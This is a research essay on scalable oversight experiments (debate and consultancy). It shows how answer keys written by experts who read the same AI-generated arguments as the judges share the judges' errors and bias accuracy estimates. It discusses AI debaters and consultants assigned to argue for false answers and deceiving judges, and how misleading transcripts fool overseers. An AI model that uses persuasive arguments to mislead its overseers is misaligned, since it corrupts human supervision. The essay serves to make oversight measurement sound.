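# Correlated Errors When Experts and Overseers Read the Same AI-Generated Arguments

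## Scoring an overseer against an expert answer key

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisors cannot check unaided. It matters because developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, argue that when raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches a model merely to sound truthful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats it as a central challenge of the field that the training signal may have to come from supervisors less capable than the system they supervise.

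Researchers test procedures that might help a weak overseer reach right answers. Such a test needs questions the overseer cannot answer alone, because otherwise a right answer may only show what the overseer already knew. It also needs someone who knows the answers, so that it can be scored. Ajeya Cotra's "sandwiching" design, proposed in 2021, meets both needs with two groups of people. The less expert group works with an AI model whose ability lies between that of the two groups, and tries to match the more expert group's performance. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used a simplified version in which a fixed list of correct answers replaces the expert group. That list is the answer key, and the experts who write, validate or adjudicate it are the key writers. The judge is the less informed person or weaker model whose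 answers the experiment scores.

Researchers have kept judges less informed in several ways. Michael and colleagues hid the source text from their judges, and Kenton and colleagues mostly used weaker models as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited people without expertise in ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The research team wrote both the answer key and 100 pairs of statements about these developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

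### From transcript to score

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. In a consultancy, the experimenter assigns one AI system a single answer to argue for, right or wrong, and the judge questions the system before deciding whether to accept that answer. The transcript is the record of the arguments.

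Experimenters usually have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a system deliberately argues for falsehoods. Kenton and colleagues concede that it makes consultancy a rather weak baseline, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in several experiments were less accurate under consultancy than under debate.

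One question from Michael and colleagues shows the steps. They used practised human debaters as stand-ins for capable AI systems, and gave a science fiction story about rival spies to the debaters but not the judge. The question was why the Russian agent Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The two possible answers were that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans or that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans.

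The judge began at 50% for each answer. The debater defending the scapegoat answer quoted a report of two Cubans under arrest who said that a "fat little Russian" had framed them. The other debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for the second answer and asked both sides for more evidence. A round later, the judge slightly favored the scapegoat answer. Its debater then quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge remarked that this side's evidence all came later in the story and that the opponent had not contested it, and ended the debate at 99% for the scapegoat answer. This matched the answer key, so the debate counted as a success.

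The consultancy on the same question went worse. The consultant had to argue that Pashkov wanted trouble for the Americans. When the judge asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other answer, the consultant mentioned the arrests and called the argument a "tough sell". There was no opponent to press the point about the invoice, and the judge did not reach the keyed answer.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final answer matches the key. Michael and colleagues also scored judges more finely, using the base-2 logarithm of the probability each judge put on the keyed answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who puts 99% on the keyed answer loses about 0.01 points. If the key had contained the other answer, the same verdict on the same transcript would have lost about 6.6 points.

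### The key has errors of its own

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and kept only those on which every reader with unlimited time had agreed with the marked answer. After each session, they asked the debaters, who had the story in front of them, whether the marked answer was correct. The debaters rated it totally ambiguous 10% of the time, and leaning or definitely incorrect another 3%. From these ratings, the team estimated that a judge could expect to score at most about 92.5%, though they add that the true ceiling may be higher, because debaters can sometimes guess the intended answer while disagreeing with it. Among the debates that judges got wrong according to the answer key, the team traced 13% at least partly to a bad question, meaning one with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong keyed answer.

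Short stories are an easy case because anyone can read the source in an hour, but people want scalable oversight for harder questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how much one experiment bears on whether an AI system is scheming, and predicts that human experts will keep disagreeing about such judgements. An answer key for these questions therefore records the conclusions of only some experts.

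Medicine has long had to score diagnostic tests against benchmarks that can be wrong. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) call the new test the "index test" and the benchmark used to score it the "reference standard". A reference standard that never errs is a gold standard, but few exist. In *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) point out that even biopsy and autopsy can be wrong. In an oversight experiment, the questions correspond to the patients, the judge to the index test and the answer key to the reference standard.

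Using an expert's answers as the key also makes it tempting to treat the expert as infallible. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn against assuming that a senior clinician always diagnoses correctly, because the assumption biases everyone else's error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, mention a similar case, in which scoring a computer's diagnoses against those of a physician assumed to be right inflates the computer's apparent errors.

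### Why one accuracy figure is enough

A diagnostic test can make two kinds of error, so describing its accuracy takes two figures. Sensitivity is the probability that the test is positive for someone who has the condition, and specificity is the probability that it is negative for someone who does not. For a two-answer question, let "positive" mean that a rater chooses the first answer. Sensitivity is then the probability that the rater is right when the first answer is correct, and specificity is the probability that the rater is right when the second is correct.

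Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to list the right answer first or second, and the rater has no position bias, so they would choose the same answer in either order. Swapping the two answers then doesn't change the rater's chance of success, so the rater is equally accurate when the right answer is first and when it is second. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore equal, and a single accuracy figure describes the rater.

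The coin toss is easy to arrange, but freedom from position bias is an assumption about the rater, and AI judges often violate it. Kenton and colleagues found such bias in their models, with more of it in debate than under other protocols. They still concluded that randomising the position was sufficient, which is nearly right for scoring. If only the judge or only the key has a position bias, the coin toss averages it out of their rate of agreement. If both favour the same position on the same listing, their agreement remains slightly inflated. For a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, and a key with 0.95 and 0.85, agreement is 0.75, compared with 0.74 for unbiased raters of the same average accuracy.

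### Agreement and its correction

Write *j* for the judge's true accuracy, *e* for the key's true accuracy, and *A* for the observed rate of agreement between them, which is what experiments report as the judge's accuracy. Judge and key agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because a two-answer question has only one wrong answer to choose. So, with no assumption beyond that,

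*A* = *j* × P(key right, given judge right) + (1 − *j*) × P(key wrong, given judge wrong).

Now assume conditional independence: among questions with the same true answer, one rater's answer tells nothing about the other's. The first probability becomes *e* and the second becomes 1 − *e*, whatever the judge did. This gives

*A* = *ej* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *j*).

Take a key with *e* = 0.90 and a judge with *j* = 0.80. Over 1,000 questions the expected counts are as follows.

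| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Key right | 720 | 180 |
| Key wrong | 80 | 20 |

The judge and the key agree on 720 + 20 = 740 questions, so *A* = 0.74. The key wrongly marks 80 of the judge's correct answers as incorrect and 20 of the judge's incorrect answers as correct. Under conditional independence, the first number is always larger than the second for a judge who does better than chance, so a fallible key understates that judge's accuracy. Subtil and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sensitivity and specificity.

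Anyone who knows *e* can undo the damage. Rearranging the agreement formula gives

*j* = (*A* − (1 − *e*)) / (2*e* − 1),

and here (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.80, the judge's true accuracy. The correction is a special case of one that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the general version to language models that grade other models' answers. Their formula has the grader's sensitivity and specificity where this one has *e* twice. Here the answer key takes the part of the fallible grader.

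The correction has two practical weaknesses. First, its denominator shrinks as the key gets worse, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable. An error of one percentage point in *A* moves the corrected score by 1.25 points when *e* = 0.90 and by 5 points when *e* = 0.60. Second, the analyst has to supply *e*. For the key above, assuming 95% accuracy gives the judge a corrected score of about 0.77, while assuming 85% gives about 0.84. Lee and colleagues estimate their grader's error rates from a human-labelled calibration set, treating those labels as the truth. An oversight experiment cannot do the same when the expert labels are themselves in doubt.

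### Estimating accuracy without a known truth

Hui and Walter offered a way to proceed when nobody knows the reference standard's error rates. Their method belongs to a family that statisticians call latent class models: the true state of each case is unobserved, or latent, and the analyst infers every test's accuracy from the pattern of agreements and disagreements. In the basic model there are two classes, such as diseased and healthy. If a share *p* of people has the disease, the probability that two tests both come out positive is

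P(both positive) = *p* × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂),

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The first term covers diseased people whom both tests catch, and the second covers healthy people whom both tests wrongly flag. Similar expressions cover the other three combinations of results.

Two tests on one population yield three independent frequencies, since the four combinations must add up to one, and the model has five unknowns. Hui and Walter's remedy was a second population with a different share of disease. If the tests behave the same way in both, there are six frequencies for six unknowns. They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The model put the tests' false negative rates at 3.4% and 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed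 by culture had found 3.0% and 3.3%, so the model came close without seeing anyone's true diagnosis. (It also needs the assumption that the standard test is better than useless, because relabelling the sick as healthy and the healthy as sick fits the data equally well.)

Oversight experiments cannot use this remedy directly. Tossing a coin for the position of the right answer sets *p* at one half in every group of questions, which removes the difference between populations that Hui and Walter rely on. With *p* = ½ and one accuracy figure per rater, their formula reduces to *A*/2. The agreement between the judge and the key is then the only informative number available for estimating both *j* and *e*. The usual solution is to add a third rater. Walter and Irwig show by similar counting that three raters on one population give seven frequencies for the seven unknowns of the general model.

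### Where conditional independence enters

The correction relies on conditional independence when it replaces the key's error rate on the questions the judge gets wrong with the key's overall error rate, *e*. If the two kinds of error are related, these rates differ, so knowing *e* exactly does not make the substitution valid.

The latent class model multiplies the two tests' probabilities, which assumes that their results are independent once a person's true disease state is fixed. Multiplying Se₁ by Se₂ treats the second test as equally likely to catch a diseased person whether or not the first test did, and multiplying the two false positive rates makes the same assumption about healthy people. The results can still be related across the whole population, where two good tests often agree because both track the disease.

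Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is harder to justify in their own application, which used two skin tests on the arm. Walter and Irwig faced the same problem with three radiologists who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. Their model's estimates showed two readers as similar and the third as less accurate, but they observed that the same figures would also be consistent with the first two readers tending to make the same mistakes.

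Judges and key writers may not make independent errors. Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and a judge who does that well will reproduce some of the writer's errors. But the question writer had never seen the debate that the judges read. Suppose instead that the key writers read the debate before settling the key, and that a misleading quotation in it persuades experts as readily as judges. How would this affect the judges' measured accuracy?

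## How a shared transcript creates conditional dependence

If the debater in the Pashkov example had overlooked the line about the Cubans' invoice, the judge might have chosen the other answer. The same omission might then have led a key writer who relied on the debate to make the same mistake, but it would not have affected a key writer who had read only the story.

### Measuring the dependence

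Two raters are conditionally dependent if their answers are correlated even among questions with the same true answer. For a judge and a key, the shared-error covariance *c* measures how strongly:

*c* = P(judge and key both wrong) − (1 − *j*)(1 − *e*).

If their errors are conditionally independent, the judge and the key are both wrong at a rate of (1 − *j*)(1 − *e*), which is 20 questions in 1,000 when *j* = 0.80 and *e* = 0.90. If they are in fact both wrong on 40 questions in 1,000, *c* is 0.02. Each still makes the same total number of errors, so they are also both right on 740 questions instead of 720. A positive *c* therefore raises their agreement.

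Medical statisticians usually need two such covariances, one for people with the disease and one for people without it. Subtil and colleagues define them this way, as does *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026). The two can differ because they have different causes. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues explain in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) that severe disease is easier for every test to detect, while in healthy people an unrelated parasite can set off several tests at once. With randomised positions and no position bias, the two covariances are equal and a single *c* is enough.

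### The path through the transcript

A causal diagram has an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences. One arrow goes from the true answer to the transcript, because a debater who defends the truth usually has better evidence to quote. Two more go from the transcript to the judge's answer and the key writer's answer. Experts also know things that aren't in the transcript, so a fourth arrow goes directly from the true answer to the key writer's answer.

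Both the true answer and the transcript are common causes of the two readers' answers. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) start from the principle that things that do not influence each other are independent once all their common causes are held constant. Holding the truth constant is therefore enough to make opinions independent if the truth is their only common cause. They give the weather as an example of a second common cause. If jurors think better of defendants on sunny days, then even among innocent defendants, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun was shining, which makes it more likely that another juror also voted to acquit.

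A shared transcript can link a judge's errors to a key writer's in the same way. Even among questions with the same true answer, transcripts vary in quality because debaters choose different quotations and an AI system's output varies between runs. When a judge gets a question wrong, the transcript is more likely to have been misleading, so the key writer is more likely to have been wrong too. If we already know which transcript they read, learning that the judge was wrong doesn't change the probability that the key writer was wrong, provided that nothing else connects the two.

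Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, model a jury with almost this structure. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and every juror finds this evidence convincing. The jurors' votes are independent given the evidence, but not given only the defendant's guilt or innocence. Holding the evidence constant is enough to make the votes independent because the jurors know nothing else about the case. An expert who writes an answer key has other knowledge of the truth, so an oversight experiment has to hold both the truth and the transcript constant.

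### Calculating the covariance

The law of total covariance gives the size of the effect. It splits a covariance into an average covariance within groups and a covariance between the groups' averages. Take questions with the same true answer and group them by transcript. Write *j*(*T*) for the judge's accuracy on transcript *T*, and *e*(*T*) for the key writer's. Then

*c* = E[Cov(judge right, key right | *T*)] + Cov(*j*(*T*), *e*(*T*)),

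where E is an average over transcripts. If the transcript is the only remaining link between the readers, their covariance within each transcript is zero. This leaves

*c* = Cov(*j*(*T*), *e*(*T*)).

Now suppose that a share *m* of transcripts is misleading and the rest are sound. Let Δ*j* be the judge's accuracy on sound transcripts minus their accuracy on misleading ones, and let Δ*e* be the same difference for the key writer. On a sound transcript the judge's accuracy is *m*Δ*j* above its average, and on a misleading one it is (1 − *m*)Δ*j* below. The key writer's accuracy moves in the same way. Multiplying the two readers' deviations and averaging over transcripts gives

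*c* = (1 − *m*)*m*²Δ*j*Δ*e* + *m*(1 − *m*)²Δ*j*Δ*e* = *m*(1 − *m*)Δ*j*Δ*e*.

For example, let one transcript in five be misleading. The judge is right 90% of the time on sound transcripts and 40% on misleading ones, and the key writer is right 95% and 70% of the time. Their overall accuracies are the familiar *j* = 0.80 and *e* = 0.90, and

*c* = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.02.

Over 1,000 questions, the expected counts are:

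| Transcript | Questions | Judge wrong | Key wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 800 | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| Misleading | 200 | 120 | 60 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 40 |

The judge and the key share 40 errors, twice as many as we would expect if their errors were independent, and 36 of them come from the fifth of transcripts that are misleading. Of the 200 questions the judge gets wrong, 120 had a misleading transcript. Learning that the judge is wrong therefore raises the probability that the transcript is misleading from 20% to 60%, and the probability that the key is wrong from 10% to 20%. Among the misleading transcripts, the key is wrong 30% of the time whether or not the judge is. The correlation between the two readers' errors is only 0.17, but when errors are rare, a weak correlation can double the number they share.

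These accuracies are invented, but judges' accuracy does vary with the transcript in experiments. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. Judges with human consultants were right 74% of the time overall. If exactly half of those consultants were dishonest, judges were right about 88% of the time with the honest ones, so Δ*j* was about 0.28. The other factor, Δ*e*, depends on how much AI arguments sway experts, which experiments on anchoring address.

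Adding more judges does not remove the dependence. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In the example above, a majority vote of five judges would be right about 86% of the time, assuming that they err independently given the transcript. With many more judges, accuracy would fall back towards the 80% of a single judge, because the majority would be right on nearly every sound transcript and wrong on nearly every misleading one. Δ*j* would rise from 0.5 to 1, doubling *c* to 0.04. Carro and colleagues found that increasing panels of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, since many of their panels consisted of copies of one model, which would share errors anyway.

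### When accuracy varies together

The formula does not require a deceptive AI system, because an honest but careless debater can also produce a misleading transcript. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of the debates, mostly because the debater defending the right answer argued badly. Often that debater did not use a quotation from the story that would have settled the matter.

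Even transcripts that help both readers can create dependence. Suppose that without a transcript, the judge would be right 50% of the time and the key writer 80%. Half of the transcripts contain a decisive quotation, which brings both readers to 95%. The other half bring the judge to 65% and the key writer to 85%. Then *c* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0075, because both readers do better on the same half. If every transcript brought the judge to 80% and the key writer to 90%, *c* would be zero.

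Some transcripts may fool judges but never experts. A key writer who checks every quotation against the full story might be right 90% of the time whatever the debaters wrote. Then Δ*e* is zero and so is *c*, even though misleading transcripts still lower the judge's accuracy by 50 percentage points. A key writer can therefore be exposed to the AI's arguments without producing a dependent key. *c* is also zero if a technical argument misleads experts but judges ignore it because they cannot follow it.

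Dependence thus requires both readers' accuracy to vary with the transcript. With more than two kinds of transcript, this may not be enough. For example, if confident rhetoric misleads only judges, misused jargon misleads only experts, and the two occur independently, both accuracies vary but their covariance is zero.

Experts might also resist misleading transcripts so strongly that they do better with them than with sound ones, perhaps because a clumsy falsehood makes them check the source. Suppose the key writer is right 98% of the time on misleading transcripts and 88% on sound ones, which still averages 90%. With the judge unchanged, *c* is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.10) = −0.008, and the two readers share 12 errors in 1,000 instead of 20. Michael and colleagues saw this kind of resistance in judges, who found the right answer more often when an AI consultant argued for the wrong one. If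 judges and experts both do better with misleading transcripts, both differences are negative and *c* is positive again.

Readers who start from different beliefs can react differently to the same debates. Carro and colleagues prompted copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. After reading the debates, the copies with the true belief improved from 91% to 93%, and the copies with the false belief fell from 13% to 8%. Experts and novices might diverge similarly. But these figures are averages over all the debates, and the sign of *c* depends on which debates help or harm each reader.

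### Other causes of shared errors

A judge and a key can also be wrong together because the question is hard. Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered the explanation that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer, so two programs can fail independently on each particular input and still fail together more often than independence predicts across all inputs. In a small constructed example, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two programs both fail on 0.37%, where independence would predict about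 0.003%.

The mathematics is the same as for transcripts, with the input in place of the transcript. Littlewood and colleagues also cover an extension in which different inputs are difficult for two development methods, and the covariance can then be negative. In an oversight experiment, a hard question can lead both the judge and a blind key writer to make errors. Experimenters can separate the effect of difficulty from that of a transcript because one question can have many transcripts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* randomised the consultant's side, so the same question could come with an argument for the correct answer in one session and for an incorrect answer in another. If both readers' accuracy changes between two such sessions, the difficulty of the question cannot be the reason.

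Shared schooling is another common cause. If the judge and the key writer learned the same mistake from one textbook, the textbook affects both answers independently of the transcript. Their errors then remain correlated among questions with the same truth and the same transcript, so the calculation above must include the within-transcript covariance that it set to zero. Keeping the debate from the key writer would not remove this correlation. Judges without expertise may share less schooling with key writers than two experts would with each other, but they can still share popular misconceptions with them.

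In other cases the judge's answer influences the key. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* distinguishes measurement errors that share a cause from errors in one measurement that affect another. Diagnostic researchers use the term incorporation bias for the distortion that arises when a test's result influences the reference standard used to evaluate it. Subtil and colleagues discuss a common source of this bias, in which researchers retest only the patients on whom the new test and the reference standard disagree. The new test's results then affect which reference results are rechecked. An oversight team would introduce the same bias if it rechecked the key only where judges had disagreed with it, or if it showed the judge's verdict to the expert who settles the key.

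Incorporation can produce the same covariance as a shared transcript. If the key writer copies the judge's answer on a random share *s* of questions and otherwise errs independently, *c* equals *s* × *j*(1 − *j*). With *j* = 0.80, copying one answer in eight gives 0.125 × 0.16 = 0.02. The cause therefore cannot be inferred from *c* alone. Here, too, the errors remain correlated within each transcript, because the key includes some of the judge's individual mistakes.

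A research team might instead have an AI model write the key. If that model is related to the debater, both may have learned the same falsehood in training. The debater then misleads the judge by putting the falsehood in the transcript, and the other model writes it into the key. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models assess the same claims without seeing one another's arguments. They applied simple classifiers to the models' internal activations and found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. They calculate that a drop from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which two models accept the same false claim by only about one percentage point. Much of the problem would therefore remain if an unrelated model wrote the key.

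Editing the transcript would distinguish this case from shared reading. If someone removed the falsehood from the debate, the judge's answers would improve, as would the answers of a key writer who had read and believed it. The answers of an AI key writer that never read the debate would not change.

### Two transcripts with the same falsehood

A key writer might read a different transcript from the judge's, produced by the same model on the same question. The readers then have no transcript in common, but the model's habits can still connect them. Let *r* be the probability that the key writer's transcript is misleading when the judge's is, and let *m* still be the overall share of misleading transcripts. The covariance becomes

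*c* = *m*(*r* − *m*)Δ*j*Δ*e*.

In the running example, *r* = 1 gives the original covariance of 0.02, as if both had read the same transcript, and *r* = 0.6 gives half of that. If misleading transcripts occur at random, *r* equals *m* and the covariance *c* is zero.

Language models repeat their mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model gives again, though perhaps in different words, in all of 15 further samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. With reasoning on, wrong answers from the open-weight model Qwen3-8B matched 77% of the time on four-option science questions, where they would match a third of the time if spread evenly over the three wrong options. They matched 51% of the time on open-ended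 mathematics problems. With reasoning off, the rates were 65% on the science questions and 38% on the mathematics problems.

These percentages are not estimates of *r*, because they count only pairs in which both answers were wrong, and because the model chose those answers freely, whereas an experimenter assigns a debater's answer. A debater assigned the same false answer twice may well find the same persuasive quotation both times, but measuring *r* would require generating several debates on each question and testing readers on all of them.

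## What shared errors do to measured accuracy

An analyst who knows that an answer key is exactly 90% accurate can still get the judge's accuracy badly wrong if the two share errors. A covariance of *c* adds *c* to the probability that both are wrong and another *c* to the probability that both are right, so their agreement becomes

*A* = *ej* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *j*) + 2*c*.

Subtracting the judge's true accuracy leaves the error in the raw score:

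*A* − *j* = 2*c* − (1 − *e*)(2*j* − 1).

The last term is the penalty that any better-than-chance judge pays for being scored against a fallible key. A positive *c* works against it. Putting the new *A* into the correction formula gives

(*A* − (1 − *e*)) / (2*e* − 1) = *j* + 2*c* / (2*e* − 1).

The correction removes the penalty completely, but it also divides 2*c* by a number smaller than one, which enlarges the part of the error that the correction was not designed to handle.

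Subtil and colleagues derive general versions of the raw-score formula above for sensitivity and specificity. These reduce to that formula when half the cases are positive and each rater has a single accuracy figure.

### The same key with four amounts of dependence

In the table, the key's accuracy is *e* = 0.90 and the judge's is *j* = 0.80. Every row has 1,000 questions, with the key wrong on 100 and the judge wrong on 200, and the rows differ only in the number of questions on which both are wrong.

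| *c* | Both wrong | Key wrong, judge right | Raw agreement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 60 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 70 | 30 | 0.84 | 0.925 |
| 0.08 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The judge gains a point for every error it shares with the key and loses one for every right answer that the key marks wrong. Raw agreement therefore overstates the judge's accuracy whenever the judge shares more than half of the key's errors. At *c* = 0.03 the judge shares exactly half, so the gains and losses cancel and the raw score of 0.80 is correct.

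In the last row, the judge makes all 100 of the key's errors, so the overlap cannot grow. Umemneku Chikere (2020) derives the same covariance range for these accuracies, from −0.02 to 0.08, in *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance*, and adds that the covariance must be zero when the reference standard is perfect.

The judge in that row disagrees with the key on 100 questions and is wrong on all of them. A perfect judge would also disagree with the key on 100 questions, the ones the key gets wrong, so both judges would score 0.90. If errors were independent, only a perfect judge could score that high, so the correction returns 1.00 for a judge who gets one question in five wrong.

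A key's accuracy and its independence are thus separate properties. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* draws this distinction for AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. Researchers often score such a system against experts' annotations of the same X-ray. This is a reasonable test of whether the system reads the image as experts do, but a poor test of whether it detects disease. A blinded reading of a separate three-dimensional scan would be independent of the X-ray, although such scans detect only about 90% of cases. Similarly, scoring a judge against a key that experts wrote from a debate partly measures whether the judge reads debates as experts do.

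### When correcting is worse than not correcting

Once *c* is large enough to make the raw score too high, the correction always makes matters worse, because it pushes the score higher still. It can also do harm while the raw score is too low, if it overshoots the truth by more than the raw score falls short. Setting the two errors equal gives the point at which this starts:

*c* = (1 − *e*)(2*j* − 1)(2*e* − 1) / (4*e*).

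For the judge and key in the table, this is about 0.013. At that value, the raw score would be 0.767 and the corrected score 0.833, each 3.3 points from the truth. Reaching this value takes 33 shared errors in 1,000, compared with the 20 that independence predicts, and the correlation between the two readers' errors is only 0.11.

Weaker judges reach this point at a lower *c*. For a judge who is right 60% of the time, the penalty is only two points, so there is little to correct, and any *c* above 0.0044 makes the corrected score worse than the raw score. Negative dependence causes less trouble. At *c* = −0.02, where the judge in the table shares none of the key's errors, the raw score is 0.70 and the corrected score is 0.75, so correcting still helps.

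Simulations in medical statistics lead to a similar conclusion. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested a correction that Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) proposed for reference standards with known error rates. On balanced questions, it is identical to the correction used here. When errors were independent, it recovered the true accuracy well unless the disease was very rare or very common. It failed when the test and the reference standard had the accuracies in the table and a covariance of 0.05.

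In a supplement, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also tried a correction that Brenner designed in 1996 for positively correlated errors, and it did poorly too. On balanced questions it amounts to adding 1 − *e* to the raw score, which would give 0.84, 0.88, 0.94 and 1.00 for the four rows of the table. None of these is closer to 0.80 than the ordinary correction's result. An analyst who knew *c* could subtract 2*c* from *A* before correcting, but *c* cannot be worked out from the agreement rate.

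A corrected score above 1, which is impossible, can sometimes be a sign of shared errors. If errors were independent, even a perfect judge would agree with the key only at the rate *e*, so a higher agreement rate produces a corrected score above 1. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found a corrected sensitivity of 1.04 in data on a laser device for detecting tooth decay. They caution that this does not prove dependence, since independent tests can also give impossible estimates.

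The absence of an impossible score is even less informative. Dependence can raise agreement above *e* only if the judge's true accuracy exceeds 2*e* − 1, which is 80% for this key. Below that level, a judge could share all of the key's errors and still receive a corrected score no higher than 1. Many judges in oversight experiments are weak by design, so checking for impossible scores would often miss shared errors.

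### The direction of the bias in diagnostic research

Positively correlated errors can make a test look either better or worse than it is. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) showed this, although some diagnostic researchers had held that such errors always make a test look better. In the paper's example, the test and the reference standard both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and their errors have a moderate positive dependence. When the disease is rare, the test's sensitivity looks too low and its specificity too high. When the disease is common, sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low.

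The formulas of Subtil and colleagues reproduce this pattern. With both covariances at 0.05, apparent sensitivity is about 0.58 if 10% of people have the disease and 0.85 if 90% do. Apparent specificity is 0.85 at 10% and 0.58 at 90%. At 50%, both are 0.78, slightly below the true values. Oversight experiments that randomise the position of the right answer always match the 50% case. An experiment in which judges look for a rare flaw in an AI system's work would be closer to the 10% case, and a single accuracy figure would not show that sensitivity was understated and specificity overstated.

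A reference standard with no false positives does not lower a test's measured sensitivity, but errors it shares with the test can raise it. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example with a reference standard that misses half of all typhoid cases but never flags a healthy person. A test that detects 80% of cases would have a measured sensitivity of 96% if its results had a correlation of 0.4 with the reference standard's among the sick, and 80% if there were no correlation.

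*The effect of conditional dependence on the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (Vacek, 1985) examined Hui and Walter's method for two tests and two populations, which is meant to correct for the reference standard's errors. According to Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, Vacek showed that correlated errors can make the method underestimate the tests' error rates and can bias the estimated share of sick people in either direction. Vacek's case differs from the one here because the method also has to estimate the second test's accuracy. But underestimating error rates means overestimating accuracy, and the corrected scores above are also biased upward.

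The two findings are compatible. Walter and colleagues compared a test directly with an imperfect reference standard, as raw agreement does, and the standard's errors can then lower measured accuracy by more than the covariance raises it. Hui and Walter's method and the correction for a known key both allow for those errors, so the errors no longer offset the covariance. In an oversight experiment with a positive *c*, a raw score may therefore be too low or too high, but a corrected score is always too high.

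The size of the bias depends on how strongly the common cause affects both raters. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulates an unmeasured patient characteristic that affects two tests, much as a transcript affects a judge and a key writer. Ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias, even when the characteristic had a moderate effect. The formulas here give a similar result. If one transcript in five is misleading and lowers the judge's accuracy by 20 points and the key writer's by 10, *c* is 0.0032 and the corrected score is less than one point too high. If the drops are 50 and 25 points instead, the corrected score is five points too high.

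### Comparing protocols

Researchers usually care less about a judge's exact accuracy than about whether one protocol works better than another. A shared transcript can distort that comparison because it affects only the judges who read it, whereas a bias that affected every protocol equally would do little harm.

In a hypothetical experiment, unaided judges are right 70% of the time. Other judges read AI-generated arguments, which fix some of their errors but cause just as many new ones, so their accuracy is also 70%. The people who wrote the answer key read the same arguments, and their key is 90% accurate. The key's errors are independent of the unaided judges' errors, but their covariance with the assisted judges' errors is 0.05. The last row of the following table adds a protocol that makes judges less accurate.

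| Judges | True accuracy | *c* | Raw agreement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.70 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Assisted, no real effect | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.825 |
| Assisted, harmful | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.725 |

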